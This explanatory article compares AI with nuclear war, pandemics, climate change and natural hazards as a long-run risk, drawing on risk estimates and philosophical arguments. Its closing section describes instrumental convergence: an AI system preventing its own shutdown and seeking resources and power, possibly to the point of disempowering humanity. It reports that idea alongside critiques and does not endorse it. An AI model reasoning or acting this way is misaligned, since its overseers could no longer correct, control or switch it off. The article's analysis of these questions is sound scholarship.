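# How AI's importance for humanity's long-run future compares with nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other global dangers

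## What it means to compare AI with other global dangers

Global catastrophic risks are events that could do serious damage to human life worldwide. The usual list includes nuclear war, pandemics (natural or engineered), extreme climate change, asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions. Researchers later added artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work for which people need intelligence, such as writing, programming, planning and scientific research. Some people who study humanity's long-term prospects now rank AI above everything else on the list. Others think this ranking is speculative, because wars and diseases have killed millions of people and AI has so far caused no comparable harm.

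The comparison reached a wide public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement called for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced AI systems, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Some specialists in other global dangers also signed, including the climate scientist Alan Robock and Angela Kane, a former United Nations High Representative for Disarmament Affairs.

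The word "alongside" leaves open how large the signatories took the risk to be. Many readers took it to mean that the risks were equally large. Reporting for *Fortune*, Bove (2023) described a threat "on par with" nuclear warfare and pandemics, and the headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) had put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Later in the same release, however, the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said that AI needs the same level of effort the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war. People can agree with that and still disagree about how large the risk is. Two days later the security technologist Schneier explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed without believing that AI could cause extinction. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and thought that matching the effort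 spent on future pandemics was "a really low bar".

The sentence also sets an outcome, extinction, beside two hazards, pandemics and nuclear war, that in most of their forms would leave the great majority of people alive. A signatory might have been comparing AI's chance of killing everyone with nuclear war's chance of killing everyone, or with the chance of any nuclear war. This ambiguity makes the signatures poor evidence of how AI ranks against the other dangers. They are still good evidence that many experts take the danger from AI seriously, and the center said that making this known was one of its aims.

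### The terms

A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. Forecasting studies usually set the threshold at more than 10% of people within five years, which today means over 800 million deaths. A nuclear war that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would qualify. The 1918 influenza pandemic would not. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) puts its toll at 50 to 100 million, roughly 3 to 6% of the people then alive. That paper also sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at about 10% of the world's population, but it counts people affected rather than people killed. Its examples of catastrophic risks therefore include mass unemployment and AI-run surveillance of hundreds of millions of people, which need not kill anyone.

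Extinction is the death of all humans, though some forecasting studies also count a fall to under 5,000 people. An engineered virus that left no survivors would cause it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) finds that this definition needs two changes before it can measure loss. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the harm lies in dying out early. Second, if other intelligent beings with good lives took humanity's place, an impartial observer might see no great loss. The second point matters for AI because an AI system, unlike a virus, might leave a successor. Greaves allows that even an AI without feelings could take over without an existential catastrophe, if it then created many beings whose lives went well. The people it replaced would still be harmed, and the argument depends on facts about machine minds that nobody yet knows.

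An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. One of Greaves's examples is an all-out nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilization. If civilization recovered two centuries later, the same war would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Grey and Segerie, citing Rodriguez (2020), consider collapse without recovery possible but extremely improbable. Anyone who agrees will rate nuclear war much lower as an existential danger than as a cause of mass death.

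Definitions of existential risk also vary. A 2022 Act of the United States Congress, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, defined it as only the potential for human extinction. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* also includes a case in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) takes control of the future and creates nothing of value, but leaves humans alive. Some of the outcomes that researchers fear most from AI are of this kind, so the narrower definition excludes them from the comparison with other dangers.

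Lock-in is a state of affairs, such as a set of values or a regime, that becomes practically impossible to reverse. One example would be a world government with surveillance good enough to stop every future revolt. The term covers both good and bad outcomes. The essay *What is lock-in?* compares several definitions, including one by Stafforini and Vandermerwe (2023) under which any property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. A permanent and effective ban on slavery would fit that definition as well as a permanent dictatorship would. No one living through such a change could confirm that it was permanent. Greaves notes that an observer writing soon after a totalitarian takeover might reasonably call it an existential catastrophe and still be wrong, because the regime might fall.

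The last term is "risk factor", which means something that raises the probability of other catastrophes without being one itself. Tension between great powers is the standard example, since it makes nuclear war more likely and may also weaken cooperation against pandemics. AI might cause a catastrophe directly, or it might act as a risk factor by helping someone else cause one. Grey and Segerie worry that a single person with AI assistance could do what once took a team of experts. If such a person released a pathogen, an analyst could count the deaths under pandemics, AI or both, and that choice would change the ranking of dangers.

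### Three questions that people run together

Comparing AI with other global dangers can mean asking three different questions. The first is which danger is most likely to kill many people this century, regardless of whether civilization recovers afterwards. The second is which danger is most likely to end humanity or permanently damage its prospects, and here recovery matters most. The third is which development most shapes the long-run future, counting benefits as well as harms.

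A danger can rank high on one of these measures and low on another. A severe pandemic might be the most likely way for a hundred million people to die, yet have almost no effect a thousand years later. A lasting AI-supported dictatorship might kill few people but do permanent damage. The comparison changes greatly when the measure is long-run influence, which includes benefits as well as harms. Nuclear war and asteroid impacts have almost no benefits, while AI might cure diseases and prevent some of the other catastrophes. Greaves reports a proposed term for the best events of this kind, "existential eucatastrophe", meaning an event as good as an existential catastrophe is bad.

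*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) gives an example of how much permanent damage and long-run influence can differ. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without extinction or a comparable disaster, and that a surviving humanity will, on average, achieve only 10% of the value of the best future it could feasibly reach. Eliminating the risk of disaster would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best future's value. Leaving that risk unchanged and making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72% (an 80% chance of gaining the missing 90%). On these figures, the shortfall in quality is 36 times as large a problem as the risk of not surviving.

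MacAskill describes the inputs as close to his own views, but the ratio is very sensitive to them. At a 99% chance of survival and a future worth 1% of the best, it is 9,801. The result depends mostly on the estimate of how far a typical future falls short of the best, which no one can measure. MacAskill concludes only that improving good futures is in the same range of priority as preventing disasters, because he suspects that improving them is harder. The example does show that a ranking of threats to survival leaves out a potentially large part of long-run importance. AI is relevant to both survival and the quality of the future, because it might end humanity and, if humanity survives, it might also affect who holds power and which values guide the institutions that remain.

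Critics of the 2023 statement also raised the issue of timing. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, whom Schneier quotes with approval, argued that runaway AI still required a scientific advance no one could foresee. They wanted more weight given to the more urgent harms of existing systems, which they said already hurt particular groups, widen inequality and serve power-hungry governments. Their objection concerns what deserves attention first, so someone could accept it and still believe that AI matters more than anything else for the long run.

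### A formula for long-run importance

A simple product captures most of what people mean by long-run importance:

long-run importance = probability of the outcome × share of the future's value it changes × how long the change lasts

Probability is the chance that the outcome happens. The share is the fraction by which the outcome raises or lowers the world's value in each year its effects last, compared with what would otherwise have happened. Extinction removes all of that value, and a bad but bearable regime removes perhaps a third. Benefits count as positive. Duration is the time from the start of the change until the world returns to the path it would otherwise have followed.

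An example with invented numbers shows how probability, severity and duration trade off, assuming humanity has 10,000 equally valuable years ahead of it. A war with a 10% probability that would halve the world's value for a century has an expected loss of 5 years' worth of value (0.1 × 0.5 × 100). A dictatorship with a 1% probability that would halve it for all 10,000 years has an expected loss of 50 years' worth (0.01 × 0.5 × 10,000), ten times as much. But if the dictatorship fell after 500 years, its expected loss would be 2.5 years' worth, half that of the war. Duration usually has the widest range of plausible values and the least evidence behind it, which is why the case for AI's importance depends so heavily on arguments about lock-in.

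The formula is related to one in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* by MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), which multiplies the significance of some feature of the world (the average value it adds per unit of time) by its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (how much of its duration depends on the event under study). In the paper's example, a feature would contribute 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of value in four successive periods. It exists in all four periods if the event happens, but only in the middle two if it doesn't. Persistence is therefore 4, contingency is one half, and significance is 4.5, the average of the two added contributions. The product is 9, the total of the 1 and 8 units that the event added. A variant of the framework includes probability as a fourth factor.

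Contingency deserves attention because it may be easy to overlook in the shorter formula, which covers it only with the word "changes". If several countries and companies are all close to building the same AI system, the system's arrival could matter enormously even though any one company's decision to build it matters little. MacAskill and colleagues also warn that multiplying averages can mislead. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be mild and short (a 10% loss for 10 years) or severe and long (a 90% loss for 1,000 years). The expected loss is about 450 years' worth of value, but multiplying the average severity by the average duration gives only about 250. Severity and duration may well be correlated for AI too, since a system powerful enough to do great damage might also be powerful enough to make the damage last.

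Importance in this sense is only one factor in deciding where money should go. It also matters how easily people can make progress on a problem and how neglected it is, meaning how little money and labour it receives relative to its size.

### Whether future people count

About eight billion people are alive now. A catastrophe that killed 99% of them would kill 7.92 billion, and extinction would kill 80 million more. Someone who counts only people now alive will therefore judge extinction about 1% worse. Someone who also counts future generations will judge it vastly worse, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while 80 million survivors could repopulate the Earth.

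Which danger ranks higher can depend on whether we count only people alive today or also give full weight to future generations. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of killing one billion people and another has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The expected number of deaths among people alive today is 100 million for the first and 80 million for the second, so the first ranks higher when only those people count. If humanity would recover from losing a billion people, the second ranks far higher when future generations get full weight. An AI takeover that killed everyone could rank first on either view if it were likely enough. But counting only people alive today removes the extra weight that the size of the future gives to small probabilities of extinction or permanent lock-in.

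Philosophers hold several positions besides these two. Greaves notes that extinction is enormously bad on the total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but that its badness is less clear on "person-affecting" views, which in their simplest form hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone. Views that give relief of suffering strong priority over happiness may not treat extinction as bad at all, though Greaves expects people who hold them to still count a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. A suffering-focused view might even put AI first, because future civilizations could create vast numbers of artificial minds that suffer, a possibility Grey and Segerie discuss. One can also care about the long run without thinking it overrides everything else. MacAskill accepts special obligations to people alive today, and observes that these generally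 favour preventing disasters over improving distant futures.

### Why computing is wider than AI

Computing includes hardware, software, networks and automated control as well as AI. Economists class it with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Its effects began decades before people could converse with machines. It also affects the other dangers, because computers help to run nuclear warning systems, climate models and gene sequencing.

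Schneier had drawn the connection in his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018), where he described AI and intelligent robots as the culmination of earlier technologies such as automation and autonomy. He argued that most of the risks of a driverless car already exist in an Internet-connected car with a human driver. He worried in particular about "class breaks", in which one flaw gives an attacker access to every device of the same type. He also expected any new risks to appear in weaker machines long before strong ones arrive. People who fear a sudden jump in AI capability dispute this.

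Some eighty years of history, benefits included, can support the claim that computing is the most consequential development of the age, and that claim could be true even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. The claim that AI is the greatest danger is narrower and depends mostly on systems that do not yet exist. Evidence for the first claim supports the second only indirectly.

Researchers use very different kinds of evidence to compare these dangers. Historians and physical scientists count the dead of past pandemics and model the smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war. These methods suit dangers that have a historical record or well-understood physics. Advanced AI has neither, so philosophers argue from general claims about how capable agents would behave, while other researchers write scenarios, test existing systems and study incidents. Experts and practised forecasters estimate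 probabilities for every danger, including extinction, though no one will ever be able to check extinction forecasts against a run of past cases. Economists study how computers have affected growth and what growth models imply if machines take over research. Others check whether old predictions about computing were too high or too low. Polls and budgets show how much attention and money each danger receives, but they don't measure how much it deserves. Psychologists run experiments to test whether people misjudge steady percentage growth and very large numbers of victims.

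## Historical records and physical models of the other dangers

Two recent surveys cover most of the evidence on the other dangers. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the academic literature on what could kill everyone and how likely that is. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, and gives estimates only where its authors thought them feasible. RAND, an American research institute, produced it for the Department of Homeland Security after a 2022 Act of Congress called for such an assessment.

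### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Asteroid impact is the best-measured danger on the list because astronomers can search for the dangerous objects individually. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives a figure from earlier work of about one impact every 500,000 years for asteroids at least 1 km across, which implies a chance of 1 in 5,000 per century. Monitoring programmes have traced the paths of 95% of these objects, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for the coming century. The search lowered the estimate by a factor of 24, close to the factor of 20 expected from ruling out 95% of the objects.

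Researchers know much less about what an impact would do to people. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago was about 10 km across. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks a similar impact today would carry a high risk of human extinction, while other scholars expect some human populations to survive. Researchers also disagree about how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Some argue that even a 1 km asteroid would not cause one, but the risk analyst Seth Baum proposes treating any asteroid over 100 metres across as a potential global catastrophe, because nobody knows how well modern societies would cope.

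Even the frequency of supereruptions, the largest explosive volcanic eruptions, is uncertain. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list two published estimates for eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material. A 2004 study put the average interval at 1.1 million years, and a 2018 study put it at 17,000 years. Willis and colleagues use a figure close to the 2018 estimate and attribute the remaining uncertainty to gaps in the geological record, modelling errors and poor monitoring. They found no credible way to prevent an eruption.

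The table gives average intervals for several natural events and the chance of at least one in a century, which follows from the interval.

| Event | Average interval | Chance per century | Source of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid about 30 m across (could devastate a city) | 100 years | 63% | Willis and colleagues |
| Asteroid about 300 m across (could devastate a country) | 100,000 years | 0.1% | Willis and colleagues |
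| Asteroid about 3 km across (global devastation) | 10 million years | 0.001% | Willis and colleagues |
| Supereruption | 15,000 years | 0.7% | Willis and colleagues |
| Flood basalt (lava flows that can last hundreds of thousands of years) | 32 million years | 0.0003% | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues |

A supereruption is by far the most likely of the events with global reach, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. Later evidence counts against an older theory that the eruption of Toba, 74,000 years ago, nearly wiped out humanity. Archaeological evidence shows that communities in South Africa thrived both before and after the eruption, and most species of great ape show no sharp fall in numbers around that time. These findings don't rule out a severe famine followed by a quick recovery. Today's eight billion people also depend on annual harvests, so they might fare worse in a volcanic winter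 than small groups of foragers did, even if extinction remained very unlikely.

### What humanity's survival so far implies

A list of natural hazards can leave out one that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from how long humans have existed. If the yearly risk of extinction from all natural causes combined is a constant m, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−mt). Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000m).

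Suppose m were 1 in 14,000. The exponent would be −14.3, and humanity would have had a chance of less than one in a million of lasting 200,000 years. The paper treats any rate higher than this as practically ruled out. At 1 in 87,000 the chance of survival would have been about 10%, so higher rates are unlikely but still possible. The genus *Homo* is about 2 million years old, and the same 10% test applied to the whole genus lowers the limit to 1 in 870,000. (The 10% is the chance of surviving if the risk were that high. It is not the chance that the risk is that high, which would depend on what one believed beforehand.)

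Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 adds up to 1 − e^(−100/14,000), or 0.71%, about 1 in 140. A yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 adds up to about 1 in 8,700. These figures are upper bounds, and the real risk could be far lower. Fossil evidence from other species is consistent with this, since even the highest estimate for mammals, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, implies a yearly risk of about 1 in 560,000.

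One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If a species needs a long time to develop science, then any species that dates its own fossils will find a long record, however dangerous its past was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest, a species has a constant chance of developing science over time, and correcting for the bias at most doubles the limits. This is because the few species that survived long enough to develop science in a very dangerous world would have done so early, and would therefore see a short record. The method fails only if science almost certainly takes close to 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in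 Europe and western Asia.

Baum (2022), in *Assessing natural global catastrophic risks*, argues that natural risks may be significantly larger than this line of reasoning implies. As ÓhÉigeartaigh summarizes it, his concern is that the record leaves out how old hazards would interact with the fragility of modern civilization. This concern is strongest for disasters short of extinction. An eruption that would ruin today's food and power systems could have happened many times in prehistory without ending the species, and each one would be counted as a survival in the calculation.

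The method also can't be used to estimate the risk from new technologies, because it assumes that the risk in past years was at least as high as it is today. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and the same 10% test applied to those years excludes only yearly extinction risks above 2.8%. At that level of risk, humanity would have a 6% chance of surviving a century. AI more capable than people has no track record to which the test could be applied.

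Natural events can provide evidence about a new technology's safety if they involve the same process. Some physicists worried that particle colliders might create a black hole or some other object that would destroy the Earth. But cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies, and nothing of the kind has happened, which ÓhÉigeartaigh counts as some evidence that colliders are safe. Nuclear arsenals and advanced AI have no such natural counterpart.

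Natural hazards that people have made worse fall between purely natural hazards and man-made ones. For example, travel can spread a disease that would once have died out with a single isolated group. Such a disease could carry a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000 only if modern conditions had raised the natural risk at least 14-fold, or 870-fold under the strictest limit on natural risk. Anyone who claims the risk is that high therefore has to explain what caused the increase.

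### Pandemics

Epidemics have killed larger shares of populations than any other danger in the historical record, though the death tolls are uncertain. Estimates for the 1918 influenza range from 17.4 million to 100 million deaths, and ÓhÉigeartaigh says it killed 1 to 5% of the world's population. Grey and Segerie use figures from the upper part of this range. One study estimates that epidemics of diseases brought by Europeans killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas.

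A natural pandemic could cause human extinction only if it reached nearly every community on Earth and killed or sterilized almost everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how this could happen, though he thinks disease could contribute to extinction alongside other disasters. Infectious disease played some part in only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008.

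We can't tell from the historical record whether future pandemics will resemble past ones. Willis and colleagues find strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase. Travel and contact with disease-carrying animals raise the danger, but medicine reduces it, and a century of medical progress makes the 1918 flu a doubtful guide to how many people a similar virus would kill now.

Engineered pandemics have no comparable record, and RAND finds little evidence about the risk from laboratory accidents or deliberate releases. A 2017 study cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh judged extinction from a biological weapon to be possible but extremely unlikely. Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, which critics consider too high. The two assessments differ mainly because the risk depends so much on what people will be able to do and whether anyone will want to do it.

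Several states ran large biological weapons programmes in the past, so there has at times been both interest and money. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own members, and it tried to develop a biological weapon. It later carried out deadly attacks, but these were local and used chemical weapons. The case shows that some groups want to cause a catastrophe, but that wanting one was not enough with the skills and tools then available. Many researchers worry that biotechnology is making such a catastrophe easier to cause.

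A pandemic could also cause a collapse without killing most people directly. In one scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes, disease disrupts food, water, power and policing. The death toll would then depend on how many essential workers stayed at their jobs, which is probably as hard to predict as the pathogen's properties.

### Nuclear war

Estimating the chance of a nuclear war takes different evidence from estimating how many people it would kill. For the chance of war, researchers have a few near misses. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite President Kennedy's view that the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was between a third and a half. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

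Near misses show that nuclear war was possible, but we can't calculate its probability from them. Nobody knows how many further safeguards would have had to fail in each case, and governments may have become more careful afterwards. Willis and colleagues found that published estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century ranged from negligible to more than 80%. They add that the risk can change quickly, because it depends on the decisions of a few people.

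Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare nuclear war with natural dangers using Kennedy's one-in-three odds of war in 1962. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the chance of extinction that year was 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their highest upper bound on the annual risk of extinction from natural causes. The comparison depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which they assume for the sake of argument, and on Kennedy's odds, which were his impression during the crisis.

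The evidence on deaths from nuclear war comes mostly from computer models. Scientists understand blast, heat and radiation well, and RAND says these could kill hundreds of millions. The larger estimates come from models of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities and industry reaches the upper atmosphere, blocks sunlight for years and ruins harvests. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Global food insecurity and famine from reduced crop, marine fishery and livestock production* that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. With a world population of about eight billion, even the smaller death toll would be more than twice the threshold for a global catastrophe.

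To make these estimates, Xia and colleagues started from six war scenarios that produced between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot. They used climate simulations to set the conditions for models of major crops and wild-caught fish, then calculated how much food would remain. Soot that rises high enough spreads around the globe, so countries far from the fighting would lose food too. Cutting food waste would make little difference to the calories available.

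The early steps are the weakest. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, a study of what people could eat after such a disaster, notes that no one has empirical data on the severity of a nuclear winter, so researchers have to assume how many cities burn, how much smoke the fires make and how much soot stays in the atmosphere. Reisner and colleagues, a rival group of modellers, predicted in 2019 that less soot would form and spread, with milder effects. If they are right, famine deaths could be far lower, but nobody can test this at full scale. Deaths could also be higher than Xia's group estimated. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, points out that the group left out crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that might follow a war.

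Even the severe models leave several billion people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers direct extinction from nuclear war unlikely, while RAND thinks the war could cause extinction through severe ecological damage. The world's arsenals have shrunk from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, which limits the worst case but still leaves enough for the larger wars in these models. Nuclear war is therefore a strong candidate for the most likely cause of billions of deaths, though the case that it would be likely to cause extinction is weak.

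### Climate change

Climate science combines direct measurements with models that have a good record over the near term. One central quantity is climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows if carbon dioxide in the air doubles from its pre-industrial level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses this research, puts the likely range at 2.5 to 4°C. The IPCC uses "likely" to mean a probability of at least 66%, so values outside the range remain possible. Actual warming also depends on future emissions.

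Willis and colleagues consider 2°C of warming likely, and catastrophic for some places and regions but not for the world. They put the probability of more than 4°C at under 1%. Five years earlier, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had repeated a rough suggestion of a 1% chance of 20°C of warming, which would make most of the planet too hot for people. These figures are very hard to reconcile. Different time horizons may explain part of the gap, because warming can continue for centuries, but the 1% figure for 20°C is a weak basis for any ranking of the dangers.

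The extreme outcomes depend on feedbacks that scientists understand poorly. Thawing permafrost might release methane, and warming might push some natural systems past tipping points after which change sustains itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes one model in which a type of low cloud breaks up when carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, more than four times the pre-industrial level. In the model, losing these clouds adds another 8°C of warming, though the modellers stressed how uncertain this result was.

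In *Climate Endgame* (2022), Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers had left the worst cases of climate change "dangerously unexplored". They also argued that climate change could worsen other global threats, which makes it a risk factor as well as a direct danger. For example, countries short of food or water may be more likely to fight and less able to handle an epidemic.

The argument drew criticism, and *Reply to Kelman* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) answered one critic in an exchange about the foundations of this research. Ord and MacAskill, who both take extinction risks very seriously, concluded that the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that even Ord's figure is too high. Much of this disagreement is about indirect effects. Someone can accept that heat and drought will almost certainly not kill everyone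 and still want more research on whether they could start a chain of wars, famines and state failures. But a lack of research on such chains is not evidence that they are probable, and neither side has a good way to estimate how likely they are.

Similar doubts apply to environmental damage more widely. Societies depend on soils, insects, forests and fisheries, and losing them would do great harm. But a 2018 literature survey found growing scepticism that species loss threatens humanity's existence, barring an unlikely development such as the loss of 90% of biodiversity.

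### Whether civilization would recover from a collapse

Most of the disasters described so far would leave survivors, so their long-run importance depends on what the survivors could rebuild. Suppose there is a 10% chance of nuclear war this century. If one such war in 1,000 led to a collapse without recovery, the chance of permanent ruin by this route would be 1 in 10,000. If one in ten did, it would be 1 in 100. The second assumption about recovery makes nuclear war a hundred times as large an existential danger, even though the war and its physical effects are the same in both cases.

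Willis and colleagues rate their confidence in each link between a disaster and its final outcome. They have high confidence that people can recover from events short of a catastrophe. They have medium confidence in their understanding of recovery from catastrophes, for which there is some historical evidence. They have low confidence about every aspect of the collapse of civilization, including its causes and whether recovery would follow.

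There are reasons to expect recovery. People live in almost every climate, and a disaster that killed 90% of them would leave about 800 million. The epidemics in the Americas show that communities can survive losses on that scale, but they are a poor guide to recovery because colonial powers took over much of the land and the societies that followed were very different. A worldwide collapse would also differ because no unaffected region would remain to help the survivors, trade with them or conquer them.

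How many people survived the first years would depend on food. The study of nutrition after a loss of sunlight describes balanced diets that people could eat after a release of 150 million tonnes of soot, the largest that Xia and colleagues modelled. The New Zealand study is aimed at finding the best mix of frost-resistant crops. Such plans could save a great many lives, but they assume that much else keeps working. The nutrition study lists the state of industry, energy and trade after a war as a major unknown, and notes that bad government policy can make things worse.

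The main reason for pessimism is that several disasters could strike together. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that some of the worst mass extinctions probably had more than one cause. When the asteroid hit 66 million years ago, vast lava flows in India had already put the world under stress. Modern supply chains might make one disaster lead to another much faster, since cities would soon become uninhabitable without power and food deliveries. A society weakened by nuclear war might also fail to stop a pandemic or deflect an asteroid. Still, he considers total extinction "a very high bar" for several of these threats combined.

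Rodriguez doubts that a collapse would be permanent. This is plausible for the human species, because scattered groups would probably survive. Whether civilization would recover is less certain, because no industrial society has ever had to rebuild without help from others. A recovered civilization might also have worse institutions than the one it replaced, and crop and climate models cannot estimate the chance of that.

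### RAND's assessment for the US government

Willis and colleagues expect overall global catastrophic risk to rise over the coming decade. The danger from supervolcanoes, asteroids and comets should stay the same or fall. The dangers from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI appear to be growing because of what people are doing or will probably do. They attribute these changes to new technology, the state of international cooperation, failures of human development that threaten social stability, and how the hazards affect one another.

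The report describes AI mainly as something that could amplify the risks of nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, destabilize governments, economies and infrastructure, and possibly leave people without control over their own affairs. It calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", partly because it depends on how people decide to build and use the systems. In 2024 it found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling with which to assess that likelihood. It says that AI risk seems to be increasing, but that the size of the change can't be determined with any confidence. For every other human-made danger, it lists ways to respond and recover after the event, but it lists none for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain.

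The report also declines to rank the six dangers by probability. It argues that the evidence behind many of the numbers would be too thin, and that expert estimates wouldn't fix this when a danger is new or poorly understood. It also argues that the dangers arise from such different processes, and the evidence about them is of such different kinds, that a single scale would be more misleading than helpful. It instead examines how each danger might unfold, what it could do, what might reduce it and how good the evidence is. It considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of basic human capabilities, so a disaster that killed few people but destroyed governments could still qualify as a catastrophe. It also weighs AI's dangers against its benefits.

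RAND's refusal to give numerical probabilities is reasonable for the comparison with AI. In a table of percentages, a frequency from craters and a guess about future machines would look equally solid, although new evidence could change the guess many times over. But a government that must divide a budget between asteroid defence and AI safety still has to judge how likely each danger is, and leaving out the numbers makes that judgment harder to inspect. RAND also warns against reading low confidence as low probability, since by low confidence it means only that its understanding of a process could easily change.

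## Arguments that AI matters more for the long run, and the objections

RAND declined to rank the dangers. The people who do rank them, and who put AI first, rely more on argument than on data. They don't need AI to be the likeliest cause of mass death this century, so someone could accept their case and still expect nuclear war to kill more people. The argument has four premises:

1. AI could take over most of the work by which people shape their future, such as research, planning, government and war.
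2. This transition will happen only once, and perhaps soon.
3. Its outcome could last for a very long time.
4. The outcome is still open, so people alive now can influence it.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known version of this argument in the *Most Important Century* series on his blog, Cold Takes. He sees a good chance that this century's technologies will end humans' role as the main force in world events. Whatever replaces humans could then build stable civilizations across the galaxy that last for billions of years. Karnofsky finds it very unclear whether this would be good or bad, so he claims that it matters greatly for the long run either way. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a related case in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), with more attention to the decisions people would face along the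 way.

All four premises have to be true, so modest doubts about each add up. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a 41% chance. At 50% each, the chance falls to 6%. Even 6% could matter a lot if the effects last for billions of years, so some critics dispute the size of the stakes as well as the probabilities.

### Work that AI could take over

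Steam and electricity changed what people could do, but people still decided how to use them. AI would differ if it could also make discoveries and decisions itself. Karnofsky focuses mainly on AI that automates scientific and technological research, including research on better AI.

Unlike AI, the other dangers could not govern in people's place. A war, a virus or an asteroid can destroy a government, but the survivors make the decisions afterwards. People would also still make their own decisions under climate change, though it may limit their options for centuries.

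The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a rival view, which they call "AI as normal technology". In the AI as Normal Technology talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, they accept that AI could transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution. But they expect this to take decades, because organizations must find uses for each new capability and change how they work, and they expect people to stay in control. If they are right, AI could still be the most important technology of the century, but it would matter in the way that steam and electricity did, and the special argument about losing control of the future would fail.

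One reply is that competition may put those who keep people in control at a disadvantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race between the United States and China would speed up the automation of warfare and might lead a state to delegate even nuclear decisions. Several states have said they won't do this, but the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. Slow adoption in ordinary businesses is also weak evidence about adoption inside AI companies, where coding agents already do much of the engineering. These points make large-scale delegation plausible, but they don't show that people would hand over so much control that they could never take it back.

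### Whether AI systems would seize power

People could also lose control without meaning to give it up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that many intelligent agents will probably pursue the same intermediate goals, because those goals help achieve almost any final goal. This is called instrumental convergence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving cognitive ability as examples. An AI system trying to cure a disease can't finish if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't value its own survival.

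Thorstad thinks this reasoning skips some steps in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve its goals, because most agents have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one. Thorstad could use more money, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. And an agent that does pursue power may want only a little. A catastrophe would require AI systems to pursue so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity.

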